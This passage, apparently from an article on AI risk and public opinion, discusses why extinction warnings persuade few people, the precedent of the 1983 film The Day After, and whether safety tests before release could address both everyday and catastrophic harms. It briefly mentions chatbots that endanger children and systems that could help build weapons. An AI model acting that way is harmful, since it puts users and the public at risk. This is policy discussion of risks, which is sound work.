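Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages are weak partly because people are reluctant to think about death and partly because they have experienced nothing comparable to extinction. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, a serious AI accident could make extinction easier to imagine and polls about it more politically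 important.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make AI a leading issue. If the crisis were unemployment or harm to children, a late response could still help the people affected. After extinction it would be too late to respond, so voters would have to react to smaller disasters or different harms. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce the larger risks. Whether this works depends on the law. A local ban on data centres may only move construction elsewhere, but compulsory safety tests before release could catch both a chatbot that endangers children and a system that could help someone build a weapon.
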